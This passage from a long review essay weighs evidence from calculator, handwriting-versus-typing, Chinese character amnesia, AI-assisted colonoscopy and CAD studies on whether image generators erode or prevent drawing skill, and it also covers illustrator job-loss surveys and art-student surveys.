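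The type of practice made no difference to the students' speed or accuracy on problems they had not practised. Practising without the calculator had helped them remember particular answers but hadn't made them better at counting through the alphabet. They were probably already about as good at that as they would ever get, whereas a beginner at drawing can still get better at judging angles.

In 2011, Pyke and LeFevre tested a way of using the calculator that might avoid the loss. As Bernett (2021) explains in *Memory for Arithmetic Facts Learned by Rote Memorization Versus via Algorithmic Computation*, one group worked out every answer themselves, while the other had two seconds to recall it and used a calculator only if they couldn't. The two groups learned equally well. But Bernett notes that both groups saw the correct answer after every problem, so people in the first group could have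 memorised it without putting much effort into the calculation, which might have hidden a difference.

*Expediting arithmetic automaticity* (Pyke, Bourque and LeFevre, 2018) compared three ways of learning new arithmetic problems: working out the answers, using an ordinary calculator, and using a calculator with scrambled keys. People in all three groups could answer from memory instead whenever they liked. Those with the scrambled calculator remembered the most answers, apparently because it was so awkward to use that they tried to remember the answer first. By the same logic, an image generator that took ten minutes to return a picture might teach people more than a fast one, if they sketched while they waited.

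These experiments support trying each problem before turning to the tool. So do the logic puzzles, where people who worked alone for longer improved more. For drawing, this would mean sketching the mug before generating an image of one. But drawing a mug takes half an hour, while remembering an answer takes two seconds, so a learner would be much more tempted to skip the attempt.

The case for learning a skill for years before getting the tool at all is weaker, because none of these experiments set out to test whether people learn more if they practise before they get the calculator. Bernett's own research offers an indirect reason to think it might help. In four experiments, undergraduates learned six invented arithmetic facts such as 8 # 6 = 188. Some memorised them as if from flashcards, without knowing that the facts followed a rule. Others learned the rule, which is to add the numbers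 and multiply by ten, then add their product:

10 × (8 + 6) + 8 × 6 = 140 + 48 = 188

Straight after practice, the people who had memorised the facts did better on a test that allowed two seconds per answer. But the third and fourth experiments suggested that knowing the rule could help later. People who knew it could work out a forgotten answer, and seeing the answer again then helped them remember it.

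This is a good argument for learning to draw before relying on a generator. The illustrator who stops drawing for three years will get rusty, but she can recover by using what she still knows, such as how to compare a nose with the width of an eye. A learner who started with the generator has no such method to use.

Bernett also criticises earlier experiments, including Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz's, for using tests without a time limit. People who had practised calculating could work out answers they didn't remember, and so seem to have memorised more than they had. This is a serious problem for a study of memory but matters less for drawing, where it makes little difference whether a person remembers the shape of a mug or works it out while looking at one.

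### Why drawing is different

The College Board, the organisation behind the SAT, points out that someone could take a defence of calculators from more than 30 years ago, replace "calculator" with "ChatGPT", and publish it today. Even if the arguments are the same, the tools may have different effects.

The calculator studies show that schools could add calculators to arithmetic lessons without much measurable harm to pupils' unaided calculation, except perhaps at around age nine. This is reassuring for a drawing course that keeps its usual exercises and lets students use an image generator for some of their other work. The studies provide very little evidence about a teenager who types prompts at home and never takes a drawing course.

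Pupils with calculators still had to learn arithmetic because schools insisted on it. In England, ministers banned calculators from the national tests at the end of primary school, which gives teachers a strong reason to make pupils practise without them. Hardly anyone has to pass a drawing test, so the teenager should be compared with a child who had a calculator but no arithmetic lessons, and no school would run that experiment.

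Arithmetic facts are also easier to learn from a calculator than drawing skills are from an image generator. A calculator shows pupils what they need to remember, and Pyke and colleagues' students, who had only looked up the answers, later answered almost half of the problems from memory. Bernett counts just 36 additions and 28 multiplications that children need to memorise once they know a few simple rules, although most children still take four years or more to master them. No such list exists for drawing, and a generated picture of a mug doesn't show the learner how to compare a drawing with a real mug or how to move the pencil.

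An image generator also leaves fewer decisions to the user than a calculator does. To use a calculator, a pupil has to turn 24 rows of 38 seats into 24 × 38. Someone who types "a mug on a table" has made almost none of the pictorial choices. A chatbot that solves a whole word problem is more like an image generator, and the results for chatbots that gave students the answers were worse than those for calculators.

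The closest thing to a calculator for drawing would be an app that measured one proportion at a time. The learner would point it at a mug, mark the top, bottom and sides, and get the ratio of height to width. They would still have to decide what to measure, draw the lines, and notice if the handle came out too fat.

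## Handwriting and typing

To write an R by hand, a child has to draw an upright line, a loop and a leg, and make them meet in the right places. When typing, the child finds and presses a key, with much the same movement as for any other letter, and the computer supplies the shape. Typing is therefore a closer comparison to using an image generator than using a calculator is. Researchers have also tested handwriting against typing in experiments similar to the one missing for image generators. They randomly assigned children to learn new shapes by hand or by keyboard, then asked all of them to produce the shapes with a pencil.

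People can see a shape often and still learn little about it. In many printed books, the lowercase g has two loops, one above the other. *Letter-Like Shape Recognition in Preschool Children* (Seyll and Content, 2022) describes a study in which skilled readers failed to draw this g or to pick it out from similar shapes. Many did not remember that it existed, although they had read it countless times. The study's researchers suggested that people know the shape badly because they never write it. They may be right, but readers also have no reason to examine a letter they can already read.

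### Learning letters with a pencil or a keyboard

The best-known comparison is *The influence of writing practice on letter recognition in preschool children*, published by Marieke Longcamp and colleagues in 2005. Over three weeks, 76 French children aged three to five learned 12 capital letters. Half the children copied the letters by hand and half typed them. They then had to pick each letter out of four shapes, one of which was its mirror image. The older children did better if they had copied the letters. The method made no clear difference for the younger children, perhaps because they could barely control a pencil.

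In *The impact of handwriting and typing practice in children's letter and word learning*, Ibaibarriaga, Acha and Perea (2025) tested both recognition and production of letters, because recognising a letter is much easier than producing one. They randomly assigned 50 Spanish-speaking children, aged five on average, to copy letters by hand, trace them over dots, type them in one font or type them in two. The nine letters came from the Armenian and Georgian alphabets, which none of the children knew. Each child practised each letter 12 times by hearing its sound, repeating the sound and producing the letter. The next day, they did the same with 16 invented words spelled in the new letters.

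The table combines the two groups that used a pencil and the two that typed. It shows the percentage of correct answers straight after the training.

| Test | Copied or traced | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a letter | 92% | 76% |
| Writing a letter after hearing its sound | 65% | 28% |
| Picking a letter out of four shapes | over 90% | over 90% |
| Reading a word aloud | 72% | 38% |
| Writing a word after hearing it | 69% | 8% |
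| Choosing between two spellings of a word | 62% | 48% |

The paper's abstract reports higher accuracy for handwriting on every test, but the groups did not differ in picking out letters. That test was easy because the wrong answers were a rotated letter, an unfamiliar symbol and a geometric figure. The last test had only two options, so the typists did no better than guessing and the others did only slightly better.

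By far the largest gap was in writing words. Children who had typed each word six times could hardly write any of them. Everyone took this test with a pencil, which the typists had not used in training. That would be a flaw in a study of word learning alone, but it makes the result more useful here because the test in effect measured whether children could make the shapes unaided.

The children who typed were also worse at naming letters and reading words aloud. Those tasks required no pencil, so having to use one on the test does not fully explain their results. Their keyboard might explain them, because five-year-olds who have to search an unfamiliar keyboard for a strange letter have less attention left for the letter itself. Each of the four groups had only 12 or 13 children, and nobody tested them again later.

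Other trials have been less favourable to the pencil:

- Kiefer and colleagues reported in *Handwriting or Typewriting?* (2015) on German preschool children who trained for four weeks. Those who wrote by hand did better at reading and writing words, but not at recognising letters.
- Ibaibarriaga and colleagues describe a seven-week German trial with the opposite pattern. Children who used a pencil recognised letters better than those who typed, but the two groups did not differ in reading or writing words.
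- In Dutch schools, 81 children aged four to six had six short lessons in handwriting, touch typing or saying the letters aloud. All three groups got better at recognising letters, by about the same amount. The lessons lasted equally long, so the fast typists may have practised more letters than the writers.

In the seven-week trial, the children who used pencils also improved more on a test of visuo-spatial skills than those who used keyboards. This is a rare sign that making shapes by hand might improve skills beyond making those shapes, as a drawing teacher would hope.

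Adults seem to benefit from writing too. In *The Effects of Handwriting Experience on Literacy Learning*, Wiley and Rapp (2021) taught Arabic letters to 42 adults, who practised by writing them, typing them or only looking at them. All three groups learned to recognise the letters with few mistakes, but the writing group learned faster. It also did better at tasks it had not practised, such as using the letters to spell and read new words. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Handwriting Beats Typing and Watching Videos for Learning to Read* that the two researchers expect children to show the same results.

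### Printing, tracing and typing in a brain scanner

In *The effects of handwriting experience on functional brain development in pre-literate children* (James and Engelhardt, 2012), fifteen four-year-olds spent half an hour printing some letters freehand, tracing others and typing the rest, eight times each. They did the same with simple shapes, such as a star, a flower and a crescent. Then they looked at all the letters and shapes while lying in a brain scanner.

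Part of the left fusiform gyrus, which literate adults use to process letters, responded most to letters the children had printed. Its signal rose by 0.85% for these, 0.76% for traced letters and 0.73% for typed ones. Tracing and typing did not differ reliably. Tracing a letter takes nearly all the same movements as printing it, so something other than moving the hand must matter.

Drawing shapes is closer to observational drawing than writing letters is, but the results for shapes were weaker. The same brain area responded more to shapes the children had drawn than to shapes they had not practised, but James and Engelhardt report no reliable difference between drawing shapes and typing them. The experiment also measured brain activity rather than skill, so it did not test whether the children had become better at recognising or producing anything.

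### Does the movement help?

Longcamp proposed that handwriting has an advantage because the brain stores the movement for each letter along with its appearance. When a child who has learned b and d by hand sees one of them, the stored movement helps the child tell which it is. Typing cannot help in this way, because the movement of pressing a key does not match the letter's shape.

This explanation fits the results from Spain, where children who traced letters did better than those who typed them. But it does not predict what Zemlock, Vinci-Booher and James (2018) found in *Visual–motor symbol production facilitates letter recognition in young children*. Over six weeks, some children practised writing letters and others digits. Both groups became better at recognising letters than children who had only looked at them. A stored movement for 4 should not help anyone recognise an R, so the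 children must have gained something more general, such as practice at steering a pencil by eye.

If that is right, it suggests that practice at making one set of shapes can help with another, which gives some support to the idea that drawing skills transfer. However, the digits and letters were similar, since all were small, flat and made of a few strokes.

Movement may help less with shapes that are not letters. The Psychonomic Society's *Going out on a limb* describes an experiment in which some people traced shapes and others only watched or looked at them. All groups improved equally at telling the shapes apart.

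### Does seeing many versions help?

A five-year-old who copies an E four times produces four different Es, one with a drooping arm and another with a gap at the corner. Because the child knows they are all meant to be the same letter, the differences may teach which features make an E and which can vary. If so, writing by hand helps because it produces many imperfect variants, and a child could learn as much by looking at someone else's.

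Li and James (2016), in *Handwriting generates variable visual input to facilitate symbol learning*, tested exactly this. They divided 72 five-year-olds at random into six groups of 12 and taught them the names of four Greek symbols, with four examples of each:

- one group copied the symbols freehand
- two groups traced them, over either a single typeface or other children's handwriting
- three groups only looked at them, in a single typeface, in several typefaces or in other children's handwriting

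The children then sorted 64 new cards into piles for the four symbols, with a fifth pile for cards that didn't belong. Half the cards were typed and half were handwritten by children. The children who had only looked at varied examples sorted about as well as those who had copied the symbols. The two groups that had seen only one typeface did worst, whether they had traced it or just looked at it. Their usual mistake was to reject a card that belonged, as if they had learned too narrow an idea of the symbol.

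This is good evidence that children can learn to recognise a category from pictures alone, if the pictures vary enough. The evidence for the exact ranking of the groups is weaker. For example, the children who looked at one typeface were reliably worse than only the group who traced handwriting. Li and James also had no typing group. They never asked the children to write the symbols from memory, so children who had looked at 16 cards might have sorted omegas very well without being able to write one.

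Later experiments have given the explanation little support. In the Spanish study, children who typed in two fonts learned no more than those who typed in one. This was a weak test, because two fonts provide little variety. *High variability orthographic training*, a 2025 study of learning words from several typefaces, also points out that typefaces can differ a little or a lot. Seyll and Content's experiment is stronger evidence against the explanation.

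### Does taking the shape apart help?

Seyll and Content thought that writing might help because it forces people to analyse a shape. To copy an R, people have to notice that it has a leg and where the leg starts, but a typist can match the whole letter to a key without noticing either.

In one study, Belgian children aged five and six were taught eight invented symbols, each made of three parts from a set of six lines and curves. One group copied the symbols by hand, and another pressed the matching key on a screen. The third group built each symbol by choosing its three parts and dragging them into place. These children had to work out what the symbol was made of but did not have to draw it.

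In the recognition test, the wrong answers included the symbol's mirror image and a version with one part moved. The children who had built the symbols did as well as those who had written them, and both groups did better than the typists. In a second test, similar to Li and James's card task, the children sorted handwritten versions of the symbols. All three groups did about equally well. This suggests that variety isn't the main benefit of handwriting, because only the writers had seen varied examples and so should have done best.

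Seyll and Content had already found the same recognition result in adults. They also describe a much older experiment in which preschool children who rebuilt letters from three paper segments became better at telling letters apart, while tracing had no clear benefit. Fernandes and Araújo reviewed 50 years of such research in *From Hand to Eye With the Devil In-Between* (2021) and likewise concluded that learning to analyse shapes could explain the benefit of handwriting better than stored movements could.

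These explanations cover how people learn to recognise letters. Writing a letter unaided also requires recalling its parts and putting them in the right places. Seyll and Content did not test unaided writing, so the children in their study who built symbols on a screen may have recognised them as well as the children who wrote them by hand, but drawn them worse.

A fourth possibility is that handwriting helps by focusing attention. *The Neuroscience Behind Writing*, a 2025 review, points out that people who write by hand can concentrate on the tip of the pen, while typists divide their attention between the keyboard and the screen. If so, drawing from observation may not share the advantage, because a person drawing a mug has to keep looking back and forth between the mug and the paper.

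### Someone who views many pictures and draws none

If the benefit comes from forming the shapes, someone who generates 50 pictures of hands every evening but never draws one misses it entirely, however closely they look at the pictures.

If variety is what matters, learners who use image generators could do very well, because they see far more kinds of hand, in more poses and lighting, than they could ever draw. Adults can already recognise a hand, so the practical benefit is limited. It would be greater for something unfamiliar, such as the rigs of sailing boats. But the children in Li and James's study learned from correctly labelled examples. If an image generator gives a schooner the sails of a ketch, the viewer will learn the wrong category, and more pictures will not help if they all contain the same mistake.

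If analysis is what matters, the benefit depends on how the person looks. Choosing the best of four generated hands is like finding the right key, since an overall impression is enough. Noticing that the thumb starts too close to the wrist, marking that area and having the generator redo it is more like the jigsaw. Doing this could make someone good at noticing misplaced thumbs, which would be useful for checking generated pictures. People in museum training likewise learned to notice more without drawing.

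None of the experiments suggests that this person would be able to draw the hand. In the Spanish study, where the same children took both kinds of test, the typists were as good as the writers at recognizing letters but less than half as good at writing them. A teacher who tested only whether learners could spot a bad drawing might therefore miss most of the skills they lacked.

The experiments also offer some guidance on tools that help people draw. In Spain, children who copied letters freehand later named 99% of them correctly, compared with 85% for children who traced them. The freehand group also wrote more letters correctly, though that difference was less certain. *Constraining Stroke Order During Manual Symbol Learning Hinders Subsequent Recognition in Children* (2020) found that children under four and a half recognised symbols less well after having to make the strokes in a fixed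 order. Adults learning to draw are very different from four-year-olds, but both results are slight evidence against software that dictates every line.

### Taking notes by hand

The best-known claim about handwriting and typing concerns students taking notes, who already know their letters. *Digital Transition and Mental Health in School Settings*, a 2026 review, similarly distinguishes between ages, reporting that handwriting may help young children learn letters and spelling, while older students benefit from typing quickly and editing easily.

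In *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Keyboard* (2014), Pam Mueller and Daniel Oppenheimer had students watch recorded talks and take notes by hand or on a laptop. About half an hour later, the two groups remembered facts equally well, but the laptop users did worse on questions about concepts. They had written more words and copied more of the speaker's phrases. Mueller and Oppenheimer argued that people who write by hand can't keep up with a speaker, so they have to decide what matters and put it in their own words.

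Morehead, Dunlosky and Rawson repeated the comparison in 2019 and added a group who took no notes. They found some signs of an advantage for handwriting, but no group consistently did better than another, including the students without notes. When they combined their results with those of other direct replications, the advantage was small and could have been due to chance.

In *Don't Ditch the Laptop Just Yet* (2021), Urry and colleagues repeated the first of the 2014 experiments with 142 students. The laptop users again wrote more and copied more of the speaker's words, but they did no worse on the quiz. An analysis of eight similar studies found the same pattern. So people do take notes differently on a laptop, as Mueller and Oppenheimer said, but this doesn't seem to do much harm to what they learn straight away.

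These failures to replicate do not weaken the letter experiments, because students taking notes already know what letters look like. The dispute over note-taking is about whether a slow tool makes people think harder about what to record. Drawing is slow too, and someone with ten minutes to draw a street has to leave most of it out, but studies of how people select words from a lecture are poor evidence about how they choose what to draw.

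### Typing Chinese by sound

Most people in mainland China type in pinyin, which spells Mandarin in Roman letters. To enter 马, meaning "horse", they type "ma" and pick the character from a list that may also contain 妈, "mother", and 骂, "to scold". They have to recognise the character but not remember how to write it. Someone using an image generator similarly types a description and chooses from the results.

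Chinese speakers sometimes find that they can read a character easily but can no longer write it. They call this *tibi wangzi*, or "pick up the pen, forget the character", and researchers call it character amnesia. It is a form of skill decay, because the person could once write the character.

People were forgetting how to write Chinese characters before smartphones existed. In his 1991 essay *Why Chinese Is So Damn Hard*, the linguist David Moser recalled asking three doctoral students in the Chinese department at Peking University how to write the word for "sneeze". None of them could remember. People say the word often but rarely write it, so they could forget how to write it even without using a computer. In *Character amnesia in Chinese handwriting*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) analysed a large collection of characters written from dictation and found that people were more likely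 to get stuck on rarer ones. This would be expected if the skill fades without practice, but it does not show how much of the fading is due to typing.

*China's language input system in the digital age affects children's reading development* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2013) reports tests of 5,851 primary school children in Beijing, Guangzhou and Jining. Those who used pinyin typing more tended to read characters less well, and the researchers concluded that typing by sound hinders learning to read. That would be a failure to acquire a skill, which is more serious than forgetting how to write a word such as "sneeze".

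Their evidence is a correlation, however, and it has other plausible explanations. Children who find characters hard may prefer to type by sound. Children who type a lot may also spend more time on games and messages and less on books. Only an experiment could separate these explanations from an effect of typing itself.

In an experiment reported in *Effect of Handwriting on Visual Word Recognition in Chinese Bilingual Children*, Guan, Smolen and colleagues (2021) taught Chinese characters to 24 children aged nine and ten and 24 college students. Participants recognised the characters better after writing them than after only viewing them, but the experiment did not test typing. The result makes it plausible that children who write less will read less well. But a child who types still sees characters constantly in books and lessons, and may see enough of them to make up the difference.

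The evidence that people lose the ability to write characters is therefore much stronger than the evidence that typing harms reading. If image generators had a similar effect, an illustrator who relied on one for years would still see that a generated portrait was lopsided, but would struggle to draw a better one. The effect on learners who have never drawn is harder to predict, because nearly everyone with character amnesia learned to write by hand at school. They can often write a forgotten character again after seeing it once on their phone.

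### How letters differ from what people draw

The Roman alphabet has 26 letters, each with a capital and a small form, and their shapes stay the same. A child can practise each one hundreds of times until writing it takes little thought. Chinese has thousands of characters, but they are also fixed and share many parts. Nobody can memorise the movements for drawing a mug in the same way, because its outline changes whenever the mug or the person moves.

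Handwriting studies are therefore better evidence about building a visual vocabulary than about observational drawing. A stock hand drawn from memory is like a letter, in that it has known parts and the person has drawn it many times. The Spanish results suggest that people do not learn such forms by selecting them on a keyboard, and they probably do not learn them by choosing from four generated pictures either. But drawing the particular hand on the table also requires judging how much it differs from the stock one, which practised writers seldom have to do with letters.

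Beginners at handwriting briefly rely on observation. The first time the Spanish children copied an Armenian letter, they had to keep looking back at it, as someone drawing a mug does. By the twelfth copy, they needed to look less. A person who draws from observation has to keep looking, because every new subject is unfamiliar in some way.

Writing a letter also requires less accuracy than drawing from observation. An R twice as wide as it should be is still an R, but a mug drawn twice as wide as the real one is wrong. Li and James even thought that messy copies of letters might help children learn. Ibaibarriaga and colleagues marked a letter as correct if it had all its defining parts in the right arrangement, so the children who wrote the new letters successfully showed that they knew the parts and how they fitted together, but not that they could judge proportions.

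Learning letters resembles overcoming perceptual constancy in one respect. A mug is the same mug whether its handle points left or right, and young children treat mirror images of other shapes as equivalent too. To read, they have to stop doing this for letters, since b and d differ only in direction. Nearly every child who learns to read manages it, so practice can teach people to attend to something they would normally ignore. But in Seyll and Content's study, children learned to reject mirror images just as well by building symbols on a screen as by writing them, so having to put each piece in its place was enough to teach this part of the skill.

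## Reports from studios, drafting rooms and clinics

People with character amnesia notice the problem when they try to write by hand, but people who use AI every day may not notice that they have lost a skill until they have to work without it, and few workplaces check. The best-known measurement comes from research on doctors who search the bowel for growths. Reports from studios and art schools are mostly opinions, which can show how people use image generators and what they fear, but not how well they draw.

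### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and watches a screen for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the same video and mark anything suspicious. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that introduced this software in late 2021. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

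Once the clinics had the AI, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This let the researchers compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
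|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, though the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 points. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, but these were so rare that the researchers could have missed a modest change.

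If the AI caused the fall, these doctors lost some of a skill they already had, because they had worked without AI for decades. The study included no trainees, so it can't show whether people who learn with the AI from the start ever become as good at searching without it.

### What else changed in the clinics

The clinics also became much busier because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Age and sex don't capture all such differences, and the clinics'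 records lacked the reason for the colonoscopy for more than a third of patients.

The results with the AI on also suggest that deskilling is not the whole explanation. In an earlier randomised trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth. If nothing else had changed in Poland, doctors using it should have found adenomas in about 34% of colonoscopies (1.2 times their earlier unaided rate of 28.4%). They found them in only 25.3%, which is below even the unaided rate, though that difference could be due to chance. Either the doctors were searching less carefully even with the AI on, or the patients or the workload had changed. Budzyń and colleagues prefer a version of the first explanation, suspecting that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because using it makes doctors worse when they work without it.

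Osmani also doubted that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. If so, they could immediately go back to scanning the edges of the screen, for example, whereas a doctor who no longer recognised a flat adenoma would need practice.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a letter with the same title as the Polish study that doctors may also shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as checking that they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if clinics fail to maintain the abilities doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. The Polish study can't test this because it didn't measure how well the doctors did the other parts.

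In another letter, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried that trainees might never learn to search the way the best doctors do. They cited an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues agreed that trainees matter but said that evidence about them was still scarce. They described their own study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

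### Two studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 doctors in Norway. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
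|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their overall rate was higher afterwards than at the start, mostly because the doctors who found more polyps did a larger share of the colonoscopies in the last phase. When the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the gain almost disappeared. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, but their results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the study doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

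Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using the tool. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so this is not a dispute between rival camps.)

However, a third study found no loss even though the AI stayed in use. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years at a centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better at it, and the others did not reliably change. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a small loss.

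The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors are the closest of all these groups to learners. By the last phase, they had an average of about 17 more months of experience than in the first, yet their unaided detection had not reliably improved. It is unclear whether the AI held them back. Pedersen and colleagues cite another study in which trainees stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies, and there was no comparison group of trainees who never had AI. Three of the seven also did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

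The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is suggestive but mixed. Any loss of skill could be greater among illustrators, who may not draw anything for months if they use an image generator. Doctors who use AI still steer the camera and watch the screen, so they keep practising most of the task.

### From drawing boards to computer-aided design

Computer-aided design (CAD) is a closer precedent than colonoscopy because it took over drawing itself. Engineers and architects used to draw plans with pencils and set squares. With CAD, they enter dimensions and the software draws the lines. If they build a three-dimensional model, the software can also show it from any side.

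To model a mug, a designer might set the height to 95 millimetres and the diameter to 80. The software then calculates how flat the rim's ellipse looks from each viewpoint. Unlike someone typing a prompt, the designer has decided every proportion of the mug. But they have had no practice at seeing or drawing the ellipse.

Students who spend hours turning CAD models on a screen might get better at imagining objects from other sides while their freehand sketching gets worse. A high score on a mental rotation test would then be poor evidence that they could still sketch. The Pratt students' results are consistent with this, since their gains in mental rotation speed were unrelated to their gains in drawing.

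Comparing students from before and after the change to CAD is also difficult because the hours of teaching may have changed too. Suppose a college replaced 100 hours at the drawing board with 40 hours of CAD, and its later students sketched worse. The cause could be the software or the loss of 60 hours of practice. A fair comparison would give both groups the same amount of time and then have everyone sketch the same object by hand.

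Even clear evidence that drafters lost skill would apply only partly to observational drawing, because drafters often drew things that did not exist yet, working from measurements and fixed conventions. This trained them to control a line and imagine solid shapes, but gave them little practice at drawing what they saw in front of them.

### Illustrators who stop drawing at work

Image generators are now changing some illustrators' jobs in a similar way. Azmi (2026), in *Hired to draw, told to prompt*, interviewed Ain Moses, a 25-year-old Malaysian who graduated in graphic design in 2025. A textbook publisher hired her to illustrate, but she told The Straits Times that she "ended up becoming a prompt editor", typing instructions into an image generator.

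She had been drawing for most of her life, so the risk for her was that her skill would decline, though nothing in her account suggests that it did. Whoever takes such a job next might never have learned to draw, since the publisher could hire someone without that skill if it no longer needs its illustrators to draw. That person would be like Braverman's newcomers from farms, who had never known the craft.

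Figures on job losses are easier to find than figures on lost skill. Azmi reports 1,087 job losses for every 1,000 workers between 2022 and 2025 in a group of Malaysian occupations that includes creative workers, advertising and public relations. The rate can exceed one per worker because some people lost more than one job. It was by far the highest among the occupations studied, but it doesn't show how many of the losses were due to AI.

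British illustrators have blamed AI more directly. *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo*, a post on the blog SmarterArticles (2026), cites a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors in which 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. In a survey by the Association of Illustrators a year later, more than 32% said so, and those affected reported losing £9,262 on average. Only 787 of the Society's 12,500 members replied, and people who have lost work have more reason to answer such surveys. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how common these losses are, but they leave little doubt that some illustrators have lost work to AI.

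If illustrators lose work, fewer people may learn to draw well, even if no learner uses an image generator. A teenager who hears that illustrators can't make a living may decide not to spend thousands of hours practising. This would affect people who want to draw professionally more than the many who draw for pleasure. There is still some demand for hand drawing. According to SmarterArticles, Moses's account of her job spread widely on Instagram and brought her commissions for a children's book and for character designs, and she left the publisher. But few illustrators can expect that much publicity.

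### What children prefer to use

Children's own preferences also affect how much they practise. In 2025, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published research on children and generative AI that included workshops in Scotland with Children's Parliament, a children's rights organisation. Children's Parliament's *Generative A.I Use and Children's Rights* (2025) describes how 40 children aged 9 to 11 in two state schools explored generative AI and discussed their hopes and concerns about it.

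The children strongly preferred traditional art materials. Tes, a British education magazine, reports that one reason they gave was a lack of pride in AI-generated work. In a separate survey of 750 UK children aged 8 to 12, only 22% said they used generative AI.

The children's preference for making things by hand is mildly reassuring, because pride in that work gives them a reason to keep drawing, whatever tools they have. But a preference expressed in a workshop is weak evidence of what a child does alone with a tablet, and these workshops may have put some children off image generators. National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute calls for more focus on how children use AI* reports that innocent prompts often produced inappropriate or potentially harmful images. The children also worried about bias and the environment. Some of these objections may weaken as image generators improve,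 but children's pride in their own work may last longer.

In *What Does Generative AI Mean for the Children in Our Classrooms?*, Davies (2025) notes that the LEGO Group funded the research, which found that children like to make things with their hands. A toy company might welcome that finding, but this doesn't make it wrong.

### What art students report

Most of the feared losses depend on students using image generators in place of drawing, and surveys can show whether they do. In *Diagnosing AI adoption among Arts and Multimedia students* (October 2025), Ribeiro, Rodrigues and colleagues surveyed 90 students at a college in Viseu, Portugal. Fifty-three had used AI in the visual arts. The share rose from 42% of first-years to 84% of third-years, although there were only 19 third-years.

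About half of the 53 students had used AI to generate or edit images, and nearly as many had used it for programming. They used it very little in traditional practice such as drawing and painting, so they may be drawing as much as they would have without AI, though the survey did not measure how many hours they drew.

When asked to sum up their opinion of AI in a few words, some students wrote "practical but addictive" or "useful but destructive". The survey had no question about skill loss, so these phrases don't necessarily mean that students felt they had lost skills. A student might call AI addictive because they ask it to choose every colour palette, or destructive because of its effect on artists' jobs.

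In *Study on Learning Experiences of Generative AI Tools in Stereoscopic Composition Courses*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 first-year students taking three-dimensional design courses in China, all of whom had used AI for their coursework. The students rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 5. Their average rating was 3.34, with a standard deviation of 0.82, for the statement that over-reliance on AI might lead to a decline in their manual design skills.

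The middle of the scale is 3, so the students leaned slightly towards agreeing. With 104 answers, the average has a standard error of about 0.82 / √104 = 0.08, so a difference of 0.34 from the midpoint is small but too large to be sampling error. The students agreed about as strongly with nearly all the other statements, including that AI inspired their designs and that AI tools had poor data compatibility. Averages for those statements ranged from about 3.2 to 3.5. The students may have been no more worried about their skills than about data compatibility, or many may have ticked similar boxes regardless of the statement.

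The statement was also about what over-reliance on AI might do, so someone could agree while feeling sure that they don't over-rely on it, or disagree because they had few manual skills to lose. Readers can't tell from either answer how well the person can draw. The students who practised alphabet arithmetic with a calculator misjudged how much they had memorised, and art students could misjudge their drawing too.

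### Whether new skills replace old ones

People who expect image generators to benefit learners often accept that some manual skill will be lost, but think better judgement will make up for it. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Aesthetic Experience and Educational Value in Co-creating Art with Generative AI*, surveyed 112 people, mostly university students, about making art with AI. Asked to choose one or more benefits for learning art, 71% chose critical filtering and judgement, the most popular option, and 36% chose improved executional skills, such as composition.

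Zhang and Xu conclude that the educational value of art is shifting from technical skill towards abilities such as critical judgement. Many of the surveyed students believe this, but nobody tested their judgement. The 36% is also hard to interpret, because the closest option in the translated questionnaire is "tool operation skills", so some students may have meant that they had become better at using the software.

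Shukla and colleagues collected over 120 articles by user-experience designers, who plan how people use apps and websites, along with 62 Reddit posts and 1,575 comments. Most of the comments they quote are optimistic. Many of the designers expected AI to do the repetitive work and leave them more time for strategy and creativity. One described treating ChatGPT as "a junior UX designer".

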